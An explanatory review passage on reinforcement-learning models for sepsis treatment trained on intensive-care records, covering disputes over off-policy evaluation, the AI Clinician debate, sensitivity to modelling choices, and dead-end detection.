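### Staying close to what doctors do

Gottesman and colleagues called old records a gold mine and wanted researchers to keep using them. They advised researchers to consider only treatments that doctors had given often enough to evaluate, and policies fairly close to normal practice. The computer would then look for the best of the decisions doctors already make. They did not expect it to discover a wonderful treatment that nobody had tried.

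They also suggested policies that give several treatments some probability. A doctor would choose among a few options, and many more patients would keep a weight above zero. This matters a good deal, since when the policy only had to stay close to what doctors do, just 167 patients kept one. The possible benefit is smaller, though, because a policy that mostly repeats what doctors do can't improve on them by much.

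Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tried something along these lines. They first trained a network to imitate the doctors, then improved it in small steps using simulated patients. They also blended the result with the doctors' own policy, depending on the patient's SOFA score. Their simulator was less accurate for the mildest and the most severe cases, so it made sense to leave those to the doctors. They estimated the value of each blend in three ways:

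| Low SOFA | Middle SOFA | High SOFA | Weighted importance sampling | Weighted doubly robust | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
| Learned | Learned | Doctors | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| Doctors | Learned | Doctors | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| Learned | Doctors | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| Doctors | Doctors | Doctors | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

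The doctors' actual average return was 9.90, so the first two methods were accurate for the doctors' own policy, which is the easiest one to evaluate. Both rank the third blend highest, and Raghu and colleagues thought it might be possible to conclude that this blend improves on current practice. But the two methods share the same importance weights, so they would probably agree even if the weights were misleading. The estimates from the model alone were nearly the same for all the policies, with the doctors' very slightly ahead. The paper gives no error ranges for any of these values. The design is more careful than the 2017 one and the result is promising, but it is not conclusive.

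### The argument over the AI Clinician

The same dispute became public over a related system. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported that the treatments their system chose were on average reliably more valuable than those of human clinicians. The AI Clinician was a table-based model with 750 patient groups, and the team evaluated it with weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, they assumed that it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose among the other 24 treatments the remaining 1%. When a doctor's treatment differed from the recommendation, the patient therefore got a tiny weight instead of none, which helps only a little.

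Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in a figure from the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors across 500 versions of the model. They argued that the evaluation lets a policy avoid hard cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

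They also rebuilt the system using one-hour windows and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) correctly replied that this rebuilt system was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. They added that the no-drug policy scored well only because its estimate included the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

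That answer is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-drug policy. But it also includes the admission that the estimator can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, and the claim that the AI Clinician was better came from the same estimator. Komorowski and colleagues called off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem. They also conceded that their dose-difference plots were flawed because they averaged the gap over each patient's stay. A patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They stressed that the system was not ready for clinical use.

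They also simulated patients under the doctors' policy, and the model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the true figure of 22.5%. But this tests the model on treatments that doctors commonly gave, and the doubt is about the less common ones. In 513 of the 750 groups, they reported, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the AI Clinician's recommendation. In the other 237 groups, 5% or fewer did. Even 5% is low for this purpose, because a patient whose doctors had a 5% chance of agreeing with the recommendation in each of three windows would have a one in 8,000 chance of counting fully.

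Ji and colleagues later rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code to examine individual recommendations. In one group of patients, most measurements were close to normal, and doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a moderate vasopressor dose, which doctors had chosen 6 times out of 632. One patient in this group was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and the extra fluid would probably have raised her risk of fluid on the lungs. In most simulations that started from her condition, the simulated patient left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would not normally allow.

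## What did later critics find, and what did Ghassemi do next?

Even with a reliable way to score dosing policies, the 2017 results would depend on many choices about data preparation and problem setup that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested how much such choices matter by keeping the 2017 network design and varying its inputs, reward and random starting point.

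### Different choices, different doses

Their baseline model already differed from the May 2017 one in several ways:

| | May 2017 | Lu and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17,898 | 7,956 |
| Window | four hours | one hour |
| Patient's state | current measurements | summary of all measurements so far |
| Earlier doses in the state | no | yes |
| Reward | survival or death in hospital, in the last window | change in the predicted risk of death within 30 days, in every window |

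The team summarized past measurements with an LSTM, a network that reads them in order and keeps a running memory of them. The study had fewer patients partly because the team used only admissions from 2008 to 2012, when the hospital recorded treatments in more detail. Because the study differs from the 2017 work in so many ways, it can show how sensitive the method is, but it is not a retest of the 2017 networks.

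Nobody knows the true value of any of these policies, so Lu and colleagues compared what the policies recommended. For each version, they counted how often the policy chose each dose combination, as the 2017 team had done. If the counts differ a lot, the policies do too, but policies with similar counts can still differ, because they can give the same total amount of a drug to different patients.

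The clearest result came from removing earlier doses from the state. The network then recommended a vasopressor in every window. Its recommended doses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluids.

Lu and colleagues think this happens because the network's inputs leave out how much fluid a patient has already had. Doctors are less likely to give more fluid to a patient who has already had six litres, and that patient is also more likely to do badly, because too much fluid can collect in the lungs. Without the earlier total, the data show only a patient who got no fluid and then got worse, so the network learns that withholding fluid is dangerous. The missing information makes treatment look better than it is, whereas confounding by severity usually makes treatment look harmful.

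The 2017 networks weren't given earlier doses either. Yet the autoencoder network in May and the November network, except in the sickest patients, mostly recommended no vasopressor. The same bias may have affected them, but it didn't lead to the same obvious overtreatment.

Other changes had large effects that are harder to explain. Going from one-hour to four-hour windows made the network recommend vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. When the team replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a similar memory network, longer windows instead raised overall fluid use by 20% and more than doubled the use of the highest fluid dose. There is no medical or statistical basis for judging which of the two networks is better. With one of the rewards based on long-term survival, the network recommended the highest fluid dose 40% of the time.

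A neural network begins training with random weights. When the team retrained the baseline from different starting weights, its vasopressor recommendations varied considerably, but the estimated values of the policies stayed similar. The estimates were therefore not a good reason to prefer one set of doses over another. The same problem applies to the 2017 work. Even if its estimated return of 10.73 were accurate, a network with quite different recommendations might have scored about the same.

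As in Raghu and colleagues' 2017 work, the choices of Lu's networks diverged from the doctors' among patients with SOFA scores above 15. Doctors commonly gave these patients the highest doses of both drugs, but the networks rarely did. Among patients with scores under 5, the networks were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. This is the reverse of sensible care, which is more aggressive for sicker patients. Lu and colleagues suspected that the networks were not accounting properly for severity and were extrapolating to treatments that doctors rarely gave to such patients.

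They suggested looking for recommendations that stay the same across many versions of the model. Doctors could check whether these make sense, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods. This would yield advice for a few specific situations instead of a complete dosing policy.

### Measurements taken after the treatment

Lu and colleagues also corrected a timing problem. If a doctor gives a drug partway through a time window, some of that window's measurements come from before the drug and some from after it. Using the average of them all as the patient's state mixes the drug's effects with the reasons for giving it.

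Suppose the invented patient's blood pressure averages 55 for the first hour of her second window. Her doctors start a vasopressor, and her pressure is 75 for the other three hours. Her average for the window is (55 + 3 × 75) / 4 = 70, so the record shows a patient with fairly normal blood pressure who got a vasopressor, although her doctors were reacting to 55. The network also can't learn that the drug caused the rise to 75, because most of that rise is already in the state. The November reward likewise misses part of any improvement that happens in the same window as the treatment. And a doctor using the policy at the bedside could only give it measurements from before the decision, while it was trained on averages that can include later ones.

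Both 2017 papers probably have this flaw. Raghu and colleagues describe the measurements and the doses as summaries of the same four-hour window, and neither paper mentions shifting one relative to the other. But the descriptions don't establish what the code did or how much a correction would change the recommended doses.

There are at least two ways to fix this. Lu and colleagues ended the window at the moment of treatment and moved later measurements into the next one, which they noted was rare in reinforcement learning. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) pairs the summary of each window with the treatment in the following window, citing a 2025 workshop paper on "temporal misalignment" by Shengpu Tang and three others. This method is simpler, but with four-hour windows a doctor may give the treatment nearly four hours after the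 last measurement in the summary, which is a reason to prefer shorter windows.

### Are four hours too long?

Nearly all earlier sepsis studies used four-hour windows, mostly out of habit. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They limited their network to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often in similar states, and included earlier doses in its summary of the patient. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the window, so that level 3 meant the same hourly rate for every window length.

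To compare the policies fairly, they tested each one on data cut into all four window lengths. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation, so the estimated return can be read as a survival percentage. For the doctors it was 94.1%. These are the results for the more stable of their two training methods, on one-hour and four-hour data:

| Window in training | Survival, one-hour data | Effective sample size | Survival, four-hour data | Effective sample size |
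|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 48 | 94.9% | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% | 47 | 94.9% | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6% | 26 | 94.9% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% | 50 | 94.4% | 144 |

Sun and Tang concluded that one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable policies overall, but the advantage is small. On the four-hour data, the first three policies are practically tied, and all four confidence intervals include the doctors' 94.1%. The order changed with the other training method. The 97.6% is the highest figure in the table, but it has the smallest effective sample size, 26 of about 2,750 test stays.

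The table also shows that shorter windows have the drawback of a smaller effective sample size, because policy and doctor can disagree at more points. The size fell even though Sun and Tang limited extreme weights and let each policy follow the doctors' habits 10% of the time.

Dividing patient data into regular time windows may cause problems whatever the length of the window. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which reports a simulated trial, concludes that models trained on such windows adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times, as they do in hospitals. Standard evaluation on old records can't detect this weakness if researchers have divided those records into the same windows.

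### When random doses win

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked whether the ranking of methods depends on how researchers score them. They compared ten policies on the MIMIC-III sepsis data using nine evaluation metrics and three rewards, including the November 2017 reward with its coefficients unchanged. Dividing the test patients into subgroups brought the total to 17,550 evaluations.

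Luo and colleagues included several policies that nobody would want to use. One picked treatments at random, one never gave either drug, and one always gave the maximum of both. They also trained a network to copy the doctors. They added these simple baselines as a check because earlier studies had often left them out, and there is little evidence that a learned policy is useful if it can't beat them.

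The rankings changed considerably with the metric and the reward, and in some set-ups the random policy beat the reinforcement learning methods. Random dosing is not good medicine, so this result suggests that the scoring is at fault. Gottesman and colleagues had already found that one estimator ranked a policy of no treatment highest. The newer study shows that the problem extends beyond one policy and one scoring method, which makes a single favourable estimate from one reward and one estimator, like the one in May 2017, much less informative.

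### From the best treatment to treatments to avoid

In 2020, Ghassemi and four colleagues used sepsis records to compare ways of representing a patient's history. According to Sun and Tang's summary, representations that used the whole sequence did better than raw measurements.

The larger change came a year later. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. Mehdi Fatemi of Microsoft Research designed the study with Ghassemi, who was again the senior author. The other authors were Taylor Killian and Jayakumar Subramanian.

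They explained that finding the best policy would require exhaustive trial and error, which is impossible with patients, so estimates of optimal policies are "largely unreliable in healthcare". Identifying the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, but knowing that a treatment has often gone badly in similar patients may be enough to warn against it. They also doubted the usual remedy of keeping a policy close to what doctors do, since those decisions may themselves be poor. They considered sepsis a good test case because its treatment can contribute to a patient's decline.

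They define a *dead-end* as a state from which death is certain whatever treatment follows. A *rescue state* is one from which recovery is certain if doctors choose correctly at every later step, though the patient can still die if doctors choose badly.

A policy should give a treatment less often the more likely it is to lead to a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues call this treatment security and state it as a condition:

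if P(s, a) + F(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(a|s) ≤ 1 − λ

P is the probability that treatment *a* in state *s* leads to a dead-end, and F is the probability that it leads to immediate death. If the two add up to 80%, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time.

Since nobody knows P and F, the team trained a network to estimate Q-values for a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If a treatment's Q-value is −0.8, the patient has an 80% chance of dying even with the best possible care afterwards. That 80% includes P and F, plus deaths from bad luck despite the best care, so it can't be smaller than P + F. A policy therefore meets the condition if its probability of choosing each treatment is at most 1 plus that treatment's Q-value, which is 20% in this example.

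This D-network works alongside two others. The R-network gets a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, and estimates the best achievable chance of recovery. It provides a check on the D-network, because a true dead-end should have a Q-value of −1 in the D-network and 0 in the R-network. The third network summarises the patient's measurements so far and the last treatment, which gives the other two some of the history that the 2017 networks lacked.

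### What the networks found in septic patients

The team used data from 19,611 MIMIC-III patients, with the same four-hour windows and 25 dose combinations as before. They tested the networks on 2,942 of those patients, 282 of whom died.

In theory a dead-end has a D-value of −1, but the estimates are imperfect, so the team set the threshold for a red flag at −0.25 for D-values and 0.75 for the R-network. These values best limited both false alarms and missed cases. To flag a patient's state, they used the median estimate over the 25 treatments, because the highest might be an error about a treatment with little data. A red flag therefore indicates high risk but doesn't prove that the patient can't be saved, and Fatemi and colleagues caution against reading it as an exact dead-end.

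Among patients who died, more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death crossed the red threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, the networks flagged 2.7% of these patients as being on a path to unavoidable death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors outnumbered the dead by more than nine to one, so if these percentages apply to the whole test group, the networks flagged about eight patients who died and about five who lived. A flag that lasts is much stronger evidence, since 32.6% of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

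The team then looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a milder warning). The 74 who died and the 77 who survived had similar SOFA scores and estimated values beforehand, then diverged. The estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors greatly increased fluids and vasopressors. By the networks' estimates, safer treatments were available at that point.

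Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead-ends. But confounding by severity would produce the same pattern. The team argues that the two groups' similarity beforehand rules out an inherent difference. That similarity rules out only large differences in the variables the team compared, and doctors may have noticed a difference outside that comparison.

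The new question avoids some of the trouble with evaluation. The team didn't have to estimate how many patients would survive under a completely new policy, so they didn't need importance weights, which can make a result depend on a handful of patients. They could compare the warnings directly with recorded deaths. Overestimated Q-values also do less harm in one respect, because although they make the networks miss more dangers, they lead to fewer false alarms.

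A correct prediction of death doesn't show that another treatment would have prevented it. The D-value assumes the best possible care in every later window, and the network must estimate the results of that care from records in which doctors often treated patients differently. Confounding by severity also remains a problem. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that some extrapolation is likely and that they had neither tested the method at another hospital nor asked doctors to review its warnings. They also insist that nobody should use the method alone to deny a patient treatment.

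### Has anyone tested such a policy on patients?

Only a prospective study, one that follows new patients, could show whether the advice helps. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) finds the field dominated by policies learned and evaluated on old records. Acute-care studies commonly use only one or two intensive-care databases. Zhao discusses sepsis as a recurring benchmark and cites the AI Clinician and related work, but mentions no prospective test of a learned sepsis dosing policy. The review is selective and covers work only up to 2025, so it may have missed one.

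Researchers have tested reinforcement learning on people in other areas of medicine. Zhao cites a 2014 study in which it controlled the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers, and randomised studies of phone messages that encourage healthy behaviour. An unhelpful message does little harm, so researchers can experiment freely. For riskier treatments, Zhao recommends starting with tests on records from other hospitals, followed by silent deployment, in which the system makes recommendations that doctors don't see. Limited use as an aid to doctors would come next, and then controlled trials.
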